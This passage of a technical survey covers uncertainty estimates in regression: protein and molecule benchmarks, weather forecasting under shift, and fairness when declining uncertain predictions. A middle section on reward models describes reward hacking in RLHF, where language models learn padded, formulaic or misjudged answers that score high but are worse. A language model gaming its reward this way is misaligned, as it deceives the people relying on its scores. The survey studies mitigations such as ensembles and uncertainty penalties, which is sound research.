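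The AAV exception shows that a shift meant to be more severe is not always harder for the models. Sampled vs. Designed was meant to be the hardest AAV split, but the models ranked its test sequences better than those in 7 vs. Rest. One possible reason is that the training data for Sampled vs. Designed also include sequences with many mutations.

The wider intervals on GB1 are weaker evidence than they seem that predicted uncertainty rises appropriately. The reported width is the interval width divided by the range of the training labels, and the training sets for the harder splits are smaller subsets of the same data. If the range halves and σ stays the same, the reported width doubles.

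Few methods combined high coverage with narrow intervals. SVI often had narrow intervals with low coverage, while the evidential network and Bayesian ridge regression often had high coverage with wide intervals. The variance output had moderate coverage and moderate width. The ensemble was often among the most accurate of the five convolutional models but also among the worst calibrated. No method did well on all datasets, splits and measures.

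Pretraining didn't resolve this. ESM-1b gave a better ranking of the predictions than one-hot encoding in 21 of 51 comparisons, and a better ranking of the errors by σ in 29 of 51, about what chance might produce. It often improved the predictions substantially under high shift, but its effect on σ had no clear relation to the shift. This may be partly because averaging over positions mixes the few mutated positions with all the unchanged ones.

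### Good calibration with a useless order

Gaussian processes and Bayesian ridge regression were often better calibrated than the convolutional networks, while the variance output and the evidential network were usually better at ranking errors. An artificial example shows how a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose the errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for half of the test variants and 2 for the other half. Model A gives every variant a σ of 1.58, which is the correct average size but doesn't distinguish the two halves. Model B gives the halves σ values of 0.25 and 0.5, which rank them correctly but are a quarter of the correct size.

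| | Model A, constant σ | Model B, right order, too small |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of ±2σ intervals | 94% | 38% |
| Miscalibration area | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| Spearman's correlation between σ and error | none | 0.35 |

Model A is much better calibrated than Model B, but its predicted variance doesn't identify which predictions will fail. Model B is poorly calibrated only because its σ values are too small by a factor of four.

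The mathematics of Bayesian ridge regression can lead to something like model A. For an input x, written as a list of numbers, its predicted variance is

σ²(x) = s² + xᵀSx,

where s² is one noise level for all inputs and S describes the remaining uncertainty about the model's weights. S shrinks as training data accumulate. With tens of thousands of AAV sequences, the second term may be so small that nearly every sequence gets the same σ. A Gaussian process can end up in the same position for a different reason. Far from all the training points, its variance returns to the value it had before seeing any data, so distant variants get similar wide intervals whatever their individual errors. Greenman and colleagues don't test these explanations, but they fit the high coverage, wide intervals and weak ranking.

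### Does measuring the most uncertain variants help?

A poor score on these measures would matter less if σ still helped engineers choose experiments. Greenman and colleagues tested this by hiding the labels of known variants and revealing each label only when a method selected that variant.

The goal of the active-learning experiments was to make the model more accurate. Each run started with a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data and added variants in stages. One strategy always took the variants with the highest σ, another sampled variants with probability proportional to σ, and a third ignored σ. After each stage, the researchers retrained the model and measured how well it ranked the test variants.

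Choosing variants by σ sometimes beat choosing them at random, especially in the later stages, but not for every method and dataset. On Meltome, choosing the variants with the highest evidential σ made the model worse after the first round, while the weighted random draw improved it. By the fourth round, both beat plain random choice. A σ learned from little data seems to be a poor guide, and some randomness reduces the harm.

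The possible gain was small because many models stopped improving before they had all the training data, and most performed only slightly better with 100% of the data than with 10%. Greenman and colleagues also found that their uncertainty measures correlated poorly with the gains in accuracy from one round to the next, so good scores for σ didn't predict which models would benefit. They recommend testing uncertainty methods directly on how well they choose experiments.

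### Does uncertainty help find the best variants?

Bayesian optimisation instead aims to find the fittest variants with as few measurements as possible. Greenman and colleagues started from 10% of the training data and counted how many of the 100 fittest variants each rule found. The main results cover the ensemble, the evidential network and the Gaussian process, but not the plain variance output.

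| Rule | Picks the variants with the highest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | μ | never beaten by a rule that used σ |
| Upper confidence bound | μ + σ | mostly about the same as greedy |
| Thompson sampling | μ + σz, with z drawn from a standard normal | typically between greedy and random |
| Random | not applicable | almost always the worst |

Choosing by predicted value alone was therefore at least as good as taking uncertainty into account. The worst result came from the evidential network on AAV, where the upper confidence bound did worse than random choice.

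A σ that hardly varies would produce the main pattern. Adding the same amount to every prediction doesn't change the order of the predictions, so the upper confidence bound makes the same choices as the greedy rule. For the Gaussian process, the two rules were nearly identical on GB1 and Meltome. Thompson sampling would then only add random noise to the greedy order, which would put it between greedy and random selection.

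The scale of σ matters here as well as the order, whereas active learning needs only the order to find the most uncertain variants. Suppose one variant has a predicted fitness of 3.0 with a σ of 0.2, and another has 2.5 with a σ of 1.0. The upper confidence bound picks the second, with 3.5 against 3.2. If both σ values are four times too small, the totals become 3.05 for the first and 2.75 for the second, and it picks the first. If σ is far too large, it dominates the choice. The evidential network's wide intervals may have caused its failure on AAV this way, but because its selections did worse than random, they must also have favoured variants of low fitness.

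Greenman and colleagues suggest that the greedy rule succeeded either because the uncertainty methods are not good enough or because these datasets are simple enough to search without exploring. They also note that earlier successful uses of Bayesian optimisation on proteins didn't compare it directly with greedy choice, so uncertainty may not have contributed to those successes.

Both sets of experiments drew their variants from random splits, so the models never had to choose among variants much further from the original protein than those in their training data. Exploration should matter most for such distant variants, and σ ranked errors worst there. The experiments also added hundreds or thousands of variants at a time. *Feedback-Calibrated Protein Optimization with Batch-Aligned Tail Arbitration* (2026) studies a smaller budget of 96 initial measurements and four further batches of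 96, and defines success as the highest fitness among all 480.

### Choosing the highest predictions changes their reliability

The model tends to overestimate the fitness of the variants with the highest predictions, so calibration over all variants can be misleading for the ones a laboratory makes. The earlier example with standard normal true values shows how large the effect can be. The forecast N(x, 1) is centered on a noisy measurement x, and its 90% intervals contain 90% of true values overall.

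Now suppose the laboratory picks the variants with the highest predictions from a pool of 8,733, the size of GB1. If it picks 960, about 72% of the selected variants' intervals contain the true fitness, compared with only about 39% if it picks 96. The ideal forecast for this population, N(x/2, 1/2), keeps its 90% coverage in both cases because it already accounts for how rare high values are.

*Is novelty predictable?* (2023) makes the same distinction for protein design. A Bayesian uncertainty for a protein does not depend on how the protein was chosen, while a frequentist one depends on the distribution the designed proteins come from. The Bayesian uncertainty avoids the selection effect only if its assumptions about the population are right, which is hard to check for proteins nobody has made. *Feedback-Calibrated Protein Optimization with Batch-Aligned Tail Arbitration* takes the practical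 position that calibration should account for the high-fitness region measured so far and the size of the next batch.

The benchmark by Greenman and colleagues measures coverage and ranking over whole test sets, so it doesn't isolate this effect. The optimisation experiments come closest to testing σ on rare high values, and σ gave no benefit in them.

### Molecules with property values outside the training range

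*Known Unknowns* (Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem in chemistry. It argues that discovering better materials and molecules requires predicting property values beyond the known range. Its method learns how differences between known examples relate to differences in their properties, then applies those relations to new examples. The reported gains are in accuracy, so they don't show whether a model could flag an extreme prediction as wrong.

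*BOOM* (2025), a benchmark for molecular property prediction, defines distribution shift by how rare a property value is. It fits a smooth density curve to each property's values, then holds out the molecules with the lowest density as a separate test set. It does this for two properties of 10,206 molecules that chemists have made and for eight properties from QM9. For a property whose values have a single peak, this removes the tails from training, much as Cells-Tails does with cell counts.

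*Improving Counterfactual Truthfulness for Molecular Property Prediction through Uncertainty Quantification* (Teufel, Leinweber and Friederich, 2025) tests uncertainty directly, including under a shift in target values. The goal is to explain predictions by showing which small change to a molecule would alter its property most. The program lists every chemically valid change to a molecule's atoms and bonds, up to a set number of edits, and keeps the ten that change the predicted value most. This is another search for extreme predictions, so it also tends to select errors.

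They removed candidates whose predicted variance was above a threshold and measured how much the error fell on the rest. An ensemble of networks with variance outputs gave the largest relative improvement. Filtering with it substantially reduced the average and maximum error on molecules outside the training distribution, and helped more when the target values were shifted. The removed molecules included unlikely structures that differed from the training data.

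The summary measure depends on how the predicted variances are distributed as well as on their order, because it varies the threshold as a share of the largest variance, not as a share of molecules removed. If one molecule has a variance ten times that of all the others, any threshold above 10% of the maximum removes only that molecule. The score for average error can then hardly exceed 0.1 even if the order is perfect, although a perfect relation is meant to score 0.5.

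In both the protein and molecular results, learned variance can help rank errors outside the training data, at least when the shift is moderate. Ensembles are also a simple way to improve predictions in both. Under a large shift, the results differ. Greenman and colleagues found that uncertainty gave almost no useful ranking on their hardest splits, while Teufel and colleagues still reduced the error by filtering on uncertainty. The protein benchmark had no ensemble of networks with variance outputs, which may explain part of the difference.

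The make-up of the test sets could also matter. In GB1's 1 vs. Rest, every test variant has more mutations than any training sequence, so σ has to separate good from bad predictions among unfamiliar variants. If a test set mixes familiar and unfamiliar molecules, filtering by σ can reduce the error just because σ is larger for the unfamiliar ones. *BOOM* keeps the two kinds of test molecule apart, so measuring the rank correlation between σ and error within each kind would show whether σ also separates good from bad predictions among molecules of the same kind.

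## Reward models that report how sure they are

Developers of language models select answers with high predicted quality, much as protein engineers make the variants with the highest predicted fitness. A reward model is a network that scores the quality of an answer to a prompt. It learns from human judgements, usually choices between two answers and sometimes ratings on a scale. Developers then use its scores in place of the raters' judgements. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Past some point the scores keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking.

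### Why the top score is a harder test than new data

Suppose a language model writes 100 answers of equal quality. The reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 on 90 ordinary answers and 3 on ten odd ones, perhaps with unusual formatting. The reward model gives all 100 a σ of 1.34, which is correct on average because the mean error variance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 ≈ 1.34².

If a new source of prompts doubled the share of odd answers, the root-mean-square error would rise from 1.34 to 1.61, so σ would be only slightly too small. The error is much larger for the answer with the highest score, because picking the highest score favours overestimates. Although odd answers are rare, the chosen answer is one of the ten odd ones about 89% of the time, and its score is on average 4.7 too high, or 3.5 times σ.

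A correct variance would help a lot here. If σ were 3 for the odd answers and 1 for the others, subtracting 2σ from every score would usually leave an ordinary answer with the highest score. RLHF makes the problem worse than best-of-n does because it changes the language model. If odd answers score highly, the language model learns to write more of them, and the reward model's training data may include few or no answers like them.

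### A variance learned from ratings

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) adds a variance output to reward models with 8 billion parameters. The training data, HelpSteer 2, has separate ratings for attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. The network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each attribute, and the reward is a weighted sum of the attribute scores. The uncertainty is the unweighted sum of the attribute variances, so a hard-to-predict verbosity rating can raise it even if verbosity hardly affects the reward. The paper doesn't report how often each rating occurs, so it is unclear how skewed the labels are.

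Lou and colleagues tried two losses. The first is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, summed over attributes. The second draws a random score from the predicted distribution, which has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and takes its squared distance from the rating y. On average, the second loss equals (y − μ)² + σ², which is lowest at σ = 0 however large the error is. In practice, σ fell to about 0.01.

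The loss that shrinks σ nevertheless gave the best scores on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model scores the better answer higher in each of 2,985 pairs.

| Starting model | No variance output | NLL | Squared error on random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-RM | 92.0 | 91.7 | 92.9 |
| Fsfairx-RM | 88.3 | 87.6 | 89.9 |

Scores were 0.3 and 0.7 points lower with the NLL than with no variance output, a small drop that is close to the variation between runs. Lou and colleagues used the NLL version to test uncertainty.

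### Are low-variance scores more often right?

On 2,000 held-out prompts, removing answers whose variance exceeded a threshold made the remaining comparisons more accurate. Filtering also improved accuracy for an ensemble of three of these networks, where uncertainty was measured as the largest gap between their rewards. So the learned variance ranks errors to some extent on familiar prompts, though Lou and colleagues show this only as curves and don't break it down by rating.

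Their test on unfamiliar inputs is weaker. The variance was much larger on multiplication problems with random numbers than on ordinary examples. But the ordinary examples came from the training set, and the three multiplication answers listed in the appendix are all correct. The test shows that the variance rises on unusual text, but not that the reward model scored that text wrongly.

Lou and colleagues also trained language models with these rewards and had GPT-4 judge the results. In one experiment, they used the reward model to rank new answers to 8,000 prompts, then trained a language model on the resulting pairs of better and worse answers. Training on all the pairs gave poor results and could even make the model worse. When they used only the less uncertain half of the pairs, the model did better than when they used a reward model recommended for it. In an RLHF experiment, a model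 trained without a penalty for uncertain answers beat its starting point in 60.2% of comparisons. The win rate was higher with the penalty at all three thresholds tested.

This is the most direct evidence that a learned variance helps under optimisation, but the paper reports no control that discards half of the pairs at random. The judge rated the trained language model, not the reward model's individual scores, so the results don't show whether σ was high on the answers that the reward model overrated. The penalty may instead have worked by keeping the language model close to its original style.

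### Comparisons say little about variance

Most reward models train on comparisons, which makes variance harder to learn. Suppose each answer's reward has Gaussian noise, and a rater prefers the answer whose noisy reward is higher. If the mean rewards differ by 0.25 and the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 1, the rater prefers the better answer 60% of the time. A mean difference of 1 with a standard deviation of 4 also gives 60%. Comparisons alone therefore can't show whether the rate is near 50% because the answers are close in quality or because the noise is large. Ratings give a residual for each answer, which the model can use to learn the variance.

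*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) found that when a network with a variance output was trained only on preference data, its predicted variance stayed strongly correlated with its predicted reward. A variance that mostly repeats the reward adds little information about which rewards are wrong. Adding coarse "anchor" labels separated the two outputs, and the resulting models were more accurate and gave better-calibrated preference probabilities. These results evaluate the predicted probability that one answer beats another, not whether σ matches the error of a single score.

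### Disagreement as a penalty

Ensembles avoid this difficulty because their uncertainty comes from disagreement among their members, which needs no training signal of its own. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. A larger "gold" reward model supplied the preference labels and served as the true measure of quality. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

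They compared three ways to combine the five scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the minimum and the variance penalty prevented over-optimisation, but the plain mean did not when the labels were noisy. This suggests that disagreement among the scores carried useful information, beyond the benefit of averaging.

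In RLHF, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation, but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty, a standard term that penalises the language model for moving away from its starting point. Preventing over-optimisation with a single reward model required a KL penalty 20 times as strong, which made the final answers noticeably worse.

Disagreement also grew during training. With noisy labels, the ensemble variance rose by a factor of about 2.5 when the language model was trained on the mean score, but by only about 20% with the variance penalty. The larger rise fits the idea that optimisation moves answers to where the reward models are unreliable. The smaller rise is weaker evidence of reliability, because training with the penalty directly rewarded low disagreement.

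Coste and colleagues' main results are average gold scores, which don't show how ensemble disagreement relates to error on individual answers. Their setup would allow a test of this, since every answer can have both a gold score and an ensemble variance.

### Errors that every member shares

Suppose five reward models score one answer 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and its true quality is 2. The mean is 3 and the variance is 4, so subtracting half the variance reduces the score to 1. Another answer also has a true quality of 2, but all five models score it 5. The variance is zero, so its score stays at 5. Taking the minimum of the five scores instead gives 2 for the first answer and 5 for the second, so optimisation will favour the second answer under either method.

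Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied how often reward models share errors. They pretrained five copies of a language model from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models. All 25 had similar accuracy on held-out data from the training source, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points for any task and model size, but their ratings diverged on answers chosen by best-of-n. Reward models that shared pretraining with the model used to choose the answer also overrated its top answer, compared with models pretrained separately. In summarisation and dialogue, two reward models with different pretraining chose different best answers from the same 16 more than half the time.

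The reward models' rankings also agreed less as RLHF progressed, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Agreement on held-out data is therefore a poor guide to agreement after RLHF. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat a single reward model. Coste and colleagues used the less diverse kind, in which all members share one pretrained network.

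Even the more diverse ensembles did not stop reward hacking. Summaries became too short when rewarded for factual accuracy and too wordy when rewarded for quality, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. In one example, every reward model gave a positive score to a long reply that didn't address the request.

Coste and colleagues may have reached a more optimistic conclusion because of the labels they used. Their labels came from the same gold model that judged the results, with only random errors added. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks. If human raters systematically favour long answers, every reward model trained on their judgements can learn to favour them too.

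A learned variance has the same weakness. If raters consistently overrate long answers and the network predicts their ratings accurately, the residuals are small and so is σ, even though the score is a bad measure of quality.

### Newer comparisons

*RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compares four ways of estimating uncertainty (two kinds of ensemble, dropout, and a Bayesian output layer) on RewardBench, whose prompts differ from the training data. It counts a confident error when the worse answer scores higher and the two answers' uncertainty intervals don't overlap. No method was best throughout, and the choice of starting network mattered more than the choice of method. Networks already trained as reward models generally did better. As the networks grew, the rate of confident correct judgements rose faster than the rate of confident errors fell.

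The bounds from ensembles and the other methods mostly had calibration errors below 0.04, but this measure penalises only bounds that are too narrow. *RewardUQ* doesn't include a learned variance output or language-model training, so it can't show which kind of uncertainty works better under optimisation.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares learned uncertainty with ensembles, using ratings of helpfulness, overall quality and severity of harm. The paper's method, UARM, predicts many quantiles of the rating and adjusts the intervals with held-out data. The table gives each method's mean squared error on the half of the test answers to which it assigned the lowest uncertainty. The last column shows how much the true ratings of those answers vary, calculated from the published error and R².

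| Answers selected by | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | Variance of ratings, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 | 3.4 |
| Split conformal prediction | 0.544 | 1.345 | 0.159 | 3.4 |
| Dropout | 0.437 | 0.949 | 0.073 | 2.4 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 | 1.3 |
| Evidential regression | 0.557 | 0.403 | 0.098 | 1.2 |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 0.432 | 0.406 | 0.147 | 1.1 |
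| UARM | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 | 1.9 |

Not all of these gains come from ranking. Basic split conformal prediction gives every answer an interval of the same width, so it can't rank answers, yet its error is 8% to 11% below that of random choice. The underlying predictions probably differ between methods, but the paper doesn't give each method's error on the full test set. Most of the other reductions are much larger, so uncertainty probably helped find accurate scores. Evidential regression beat the ensemble on two datasets and lost on the third, so neither learned uncertainty nor ensemble disagreement is clearly better. The comparison doesn't include a plain mean-and-variance network.

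The last column suggests that on UltraFeedback the ensemble selects answers with similar ratings, presumably the common ones, and leaves most of the unusual ratings in the uncertain half. The half it is most sure of has a squared error 68% lower than a random half, but the ratings in it also vary 62% less, so R² rises only from 0.563 to 0.632. That can be useful, but it doesn't show that uncertainty separates good from bad predictions among answers with rare ratings. UARM's result on PKU-SafeRLHF is less open to this objection, because its error is 92% lower and the ratings vary only about 25% less. None of these reward-model studies reports results by how rare a rating is.

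Pan and colleagues also propose using the intervals in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of RLHF that compares several answers to one prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. This result, the advantage, determines how strongly training favours the answer. In their example, a padded answer wrongly scores 20 and a useful one scores 8. The four answers' scores average 9, so the padded answer's advantage is 1.66 and the useful one's is −0.15.

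UARM estimates a noise variance Nᵢ for each answer from its interval width. It subtracts the average Nᵢ from the variance of the scores to get a signal variance S. It then computes the advantages using √S as the standard deviation and multiplies each one by S/(S + Nᵢ). If the noise has a standard deviation of 8 for the padded answer and 2 for the other three, S is about 25. The padded answer's advantage falls to 0.62, but the useful answer's remains negative at −0.17 because the padded answer's score still counts fully in the group average.

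The formula for Nᵢ also divides the full width of a 90% interval, rather than half the width, by 1.645, which makes the noise variance four times too large even when the interval is correct. According to the abstract, UARM reduces reward hacking, but the experiments cover only the reward model, and language-model training is left to future work. The interval widths are set using held-out data from the same source as the reward model's training data, so the coverage guarantee no longer holds once language-model training has changed the answers.

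## What happens to rare groups when a model declines its most uncertain cases

Removing the most uncertain predictions lowered the average error for reward models, as it did for electrocardiograms. But the average error can fall while the error for a small group rises. An overall curve of error against prediction rate doesn't show whether this happens, because it depends on how σ orders the errors within that group.

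### A weather test with a new season and new climates

*Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) includes a large test of declining uncertain cases under distribution shift, built from Yandex's weather service records. Models must predict air temperature from 123 inputs, mostly the outputs of conventional weather models. The 3.1 million training records run from September 2018 to early April 2019 and cover tropical, dry and mild temperate climates. About half of the 1.14 million test records match these months and climates. The rest come from snow and polar climates between mid-May and early July 2019, so the season and the climate change together. Polar records make up only 4.5% of the test set.

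Malinin and colleagues mainly used sets of decision trees rather than neural networks. They built these models with CatBoost and trained them on the Gaussian NLL to output a mean and a variance. An appendix adds the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. *More layers! End-to-end regression and uncertainty on tabular data with deep learning* (Bondarenko, 2021) describes the ensemble of 20 neural networks that won a public competition on this task. A single CatBoost model's RMSE rose from 1.60 °C on familiar records to 2.60 °C on shifted ones, and a single FT-Transformer's rose from 1.62 °C to 2.40 °C.

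### What the retention score rewards

To score the uncertainties, Malinin and colleagues replace declined forecasts with the true temperatures, starting with the most uncertain, and plot the mean squared error over the whole test set at each step. The area under this curve is the R-AUC, and lower is better. Each declined forecast counts as an error of zero, so the error falls even if forecasts are declined in random order. A random order gives an area of half the mean squared error with no forecasts declined, which is a baseline for judging the published scores.

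| Model | RMSE (°C) | R-AUC expected from a random order | Reported R-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree model | 2.16 | 2.33 | 2.320 |
| Ten tree models | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.335 |
| One FT-Transformer | 2.05 | 2.10 | 1.386 |
| FT-Transformer with dropout | 2.01 | 2.02 | 1.321 |
| Ensemble of FT-Transformers | 1.92 | 1.84 | 1.168 |

By this score, a single tree model's variance was almost useless for choosing which forecasts to decline, while a single neural network's variance cut the area by about a third. *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* (Lakara, Seth and colleagues, 2021) confirms the first result on a smaller test set. The single tree model scored 1.887 with its learned variance and 1.953 when every forecast was given the same uncertainty value.

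A few very large errors with low variances could explain this, because the R-AUC uses squared errors. Malinin and colleagues therefore also report the F1-AUC, which measures how well low uncertainty picks out forecasts within 1 °C of the truth. On this measure, Lakara and colleagues' single tree model did better with its variance (0.443) than with the constant score (0.385).

A low R-AUC can come from accurate forecasts or from ranking cases well by uncertainty. Bondarenko's winning ensemble scored 1.141, but we can't tell from that score alone which of the two improved. The FT-Transformer with dropout had a slightly higher RMSE than the ten tree models but a lower R-AUC, so it probably ranked cases a little better.

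In Lakara and colleagues' tests of the tree ensemble, the R-AUC was 1.419 for the average learned variance, 1.287 for disagreement, and 1.271 for their sum. On the full test set, disagreement was better than the sum at telling shifted records from familiar ones (an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.66), but the sum had the better F1-AUC. As in the image benchmark, unfamiliarity and error were only loosely related.

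The predicted variances were poorly scaled. Lakara and colleagues report an ENCE of 3.55 for the single tree model and 1.08 for the ensemble. If σ was too small in every bin, errors were on average 4.6 times the predicted size for the single model and 2.1 times for the ensemble. Lakara and colleagues also propose an uncertainty score that cuts the ensemble's R-AUC to 0.584, but its formula appears to include the true temperature, which isn't known when someone must decide whether to issue a forecast.

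### A group that gets worse

These retention scores pool all the climates, so they could hide a failure on polar records. For example, suppose a test set has 900 common cases and 100 rare ones, and the model declines every case with σ above 4.

| Group | Cases | σ | Error | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 450 | 1 | 1 | predict |
| Common | 450 | 5 | 5 | decline |
| Rare | 50 | 2 | 8 | predict |
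| Rare | 50 | 6 | 4 | decline |

When the model declines its most uncertain cases, the overall mean error falls from 3.3 to 1.7. The common group's mean error falls from 3 to 1, but the rare group's rises from 6 to 8 because its cases with larger errors have lower σ. The model answers half of the cases in each group, so comparing prediction rates wouldn't reveal the problem.

A retention curve drawn for the rare group alone wouldn't reveal the failure either, because it would count the 50 declined cases as having zero error and show the group's error falling from 6 to 4. To see the failure, a tester has to average the error over only the accepted cases in each group.

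A stricter threshold of 1.5 would lower the overall error to 1, but only by declining every rare case. A looser threshold of 5.5 would decline only the 50 rare cases with the smaller errors. The rare group's error would again be 8, while the overall error would fall only from 3.30 to 3.26.

### Medical costs, crime rates and test scores

Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, found this pattern in trained networks. Their Insurance dataset, partly simulated from census statistics, has annual medical costs for 662 women and 338 men. The researchers dropped half of the men at random to create an imbalance. A small mean-and-variance network predicted the costs from five inputs, such as age and body mass index, but not sex. As the network declined more cases, the error on the rest fell for women and rose for men. In a second design, where a separate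 network learned the variance from the squared residuals, the error rose for both groups.

The Crime dataset covers violent crime in 1,994 US communities, and the minority group is the 532 where at least 20% of residents are Black. Error tended to fall for both groups as the models declined more cases, even with the plain networks. But when Shah and colleagues split the other communities into two groups, the plain network's error no longer fell consistently for the same 532. That network doesn't use group labels, so the difference must come from variation between training runs or from how strictly they judged the curves.

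A third dataset, IHDP, contains simulated cognitive test scores for premature infants. The plain network's error for infants in the control group, who had not received extra care, rose as the prediction rate fell.

All these test sets are small. A fifth of the Insurance data is 200 people, about 68 of them men. At a prediction rate of 20%, the men's error would be calculated from roughly 14 people.

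### When every group's error must fall

Shah and colleagues trace the problem to σ learning mostly from the majority. In their artificial example, two inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and 90% of cases belong to the majority. The noise variance is 0.1x₁ + 0.15x₂ for the majority and 0.1x₁ + 0.15(1 − x₂) for the minority. A network that doesn't receive the group label can at best learn the average of the two, weighted by group size:

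σ²(x) = 0.1x₁ + 0.12x₂ + 0.015.

At x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0, σ² is 0.065, but the minority's true variance is 0.2. At x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1, σ² is 0.185, but the minority's true variance is 0.05. A threshold on σ² therefore tends to keep the minority's noisiest cases. An uncertainty score that uses only x₁ ranks cases correctly in both groups, but the overall error is slightly higher.

They call the property they want monotonic selective risk. For a group d and a threshold τ on the variance, let

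MSE(τ, d) = E[(y − μ(x))² | σ²(x) ≤ τ, group d].

The property holds if lowering τ never raises this error for any group. Shah and colleagues prove that the property follows from a condition called sufficiency. The network's internal features Φ(x) for input x are sufficient if, once they are known, the group gives no further information about y. The proof also assumes that μ and σ² are the true mean and variance of y given those features.

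Under these conditions, the expected squared error for a member of any group equals σ². A group's error at threshold τ is therefore the average σ² of its accepted members, which is at most τ. Lowering the threshold from τ′ to τ removes only members whose σ² is above τ, so the average of the rest cannot rise. The same proof works under the weaker condition that the mean and variance of y given the features are the same in every group.

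This conclusion holds if, within each group, the expected squared error never falls as σ² rises, even when σ² has the wrong scale. The rare group in the worked example violates this condition. The theorem doesn't guarantee that groups end up with equal errors or equal prediction rates.

### Training for sufficiency

Shah and colleagues' first method encourages sufficiency with an extra penalty during training:

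1. Train a network with shared features and one mean-and-variance output on the NLL.
2. On top of the same features, fit a separate mean-and-variance output for each group.
3. For each training case, compare the log-likelihood of its label under its own group's output with that under the output of a randomly drawn group.
4. Adjust the features to reduce both the NLL and the average difference, and repeat from step 2.

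If the features are sufficient, the group outputs match and the penalty is zero. The second method applies the same idea to squared errors, using separate networks for the mean and the variance. Both methods need group labels for training but not for new cases.

The table gives the area under each group's curve of mean squared error against prediction rate, where lower is better.

| Dataset | Design | Majority, plain | Majority, penalty | Minority, plain | Minority, penalty |
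|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | One network | 0.0342 | 0.0207 | 0.0442 | 0.0167 |
| Insurance | Separate networks | 0.0129 | 0.0087 | 0.0175 | 0.0120 |
| Crime | One network | 0.0040 | 0.0045 | 0.0345 | 0.0296 |
| Crime | Separate networks | 0.0060 | 0.0082 | 0.0442 | 0.0375 |
| IHDP, treated | One network | 0.2000 | 0.2024 | 0.3509 | 0.2849 |
| IHDP, control | One network | 0.2144 | 0.2169 | 0.1983 | 0.1877 |

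The penalty lowered the minority's area in all six comparisons and raised the majority's in four. On Crime, the minority's area was still several times the majority's. For the treated infants, the improvement was smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

The area can also fall because the predictions improve at every prediction rate, so a smaller area doesn't show that σ orders the errors better. The curves are more direct evidence. With the penalty, the single network's error on accepted cases for men in the Insurance data stayed roughly flat as it declined more cases, whereas without the penalty it rose.

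*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) found the same problem in classification. Declining the least confident cases raised average accuracy on all five datasets. For the worst-performing group, it lowered accuracy on one dataset, had mixed effects on three, and raised accuracy on the fifth, but more slowly than for other groups. The models made unusually many confident mistakes on the worst-performing groups. When the researchers used group labels in training to make accuracy more equal across groups, declining cases raised accuracy for every group.

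### Groups known from the input

A weather service knows a station's climate before it issues a forecast, so it can set a separate threshold for polar stations. It needs past polar temperatures to choose that threshold, which determines how many polar forecasts it declines. But a separate threshold can't correct the ranking if σ is lower for forecasts with larger errors. In the worked example, the rare cases with an error of 8 have the lowest σ in their group, so any upper limit on σ that keeps some rare cases keeps those.

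The service also has to pick the right groups to check. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) examines prediction intervals for the progression of Alzheimer's disease. Overall coverage was correct, but coverage for the highest-risk subgroups was too low in 57 of 68 comparisons. The shortfalls were concentrated more in groups defined by clinical risk than in demographic groups. For one group with severe symptoms, 90% intervals had 83% coverage. A check by sex alone could have missed this.

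### Rare labels known only afterwards

The network can't use an eighty-year-old's age to choose a threshold, because it has to predict that age. Suppose a network receives two kinds of photograph and gives the ideal mean and standard deviation for each.

| Photograph | People aged 60 | People aged 80 | μ | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks sixty | 990 | 10 | 60.2 | 2.0 |
| Could be either | 50 | 50 | 70 | 10 |

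If the network declines every photograph with σ above 5, the overall mean absolute error falls from 1.27 years to 0.40. For sixty-year-olds it falls from 0.67 to 0.20, but for eighty-year-olds it rises from 11.6 to 19.8, because the network declines those who look as if they might be eighty and keeps the ten who look sixty.

No threshold can remove only those ten, because their photographs have the same μ and σ as 990 correct or nearly correct cases. A threshold that depends on the predicted age has the same limit, and so do HypUC's bins when the network predicts normal potassium for patients whose potassium is high.

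Sufficiency can't help here either. If the group is "people aged 80", knowing the group reveals the age, so the group adds information unless the features already identify every eighty-year-old. The theorem therefore applies to groups such as men or polar stations, but generally not to the few-shot ages of AgeDB-DIR. Rising error among rare labels doesn't prove that σ is wrong, as with coverage grouped by true label. In this example, σ is exactly right for both kinds of photograph.

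Declining uncertain cases didn't make any prediction worse, since the ten large errors were there before any cases were declined. The danger is that people check accepted predictions less carefully. Someone running an age check would need to know that the network still gives a prediction for 17% of eighty-year-olds and is wrong by almost 20 years on each.

### Selective regression since 2025

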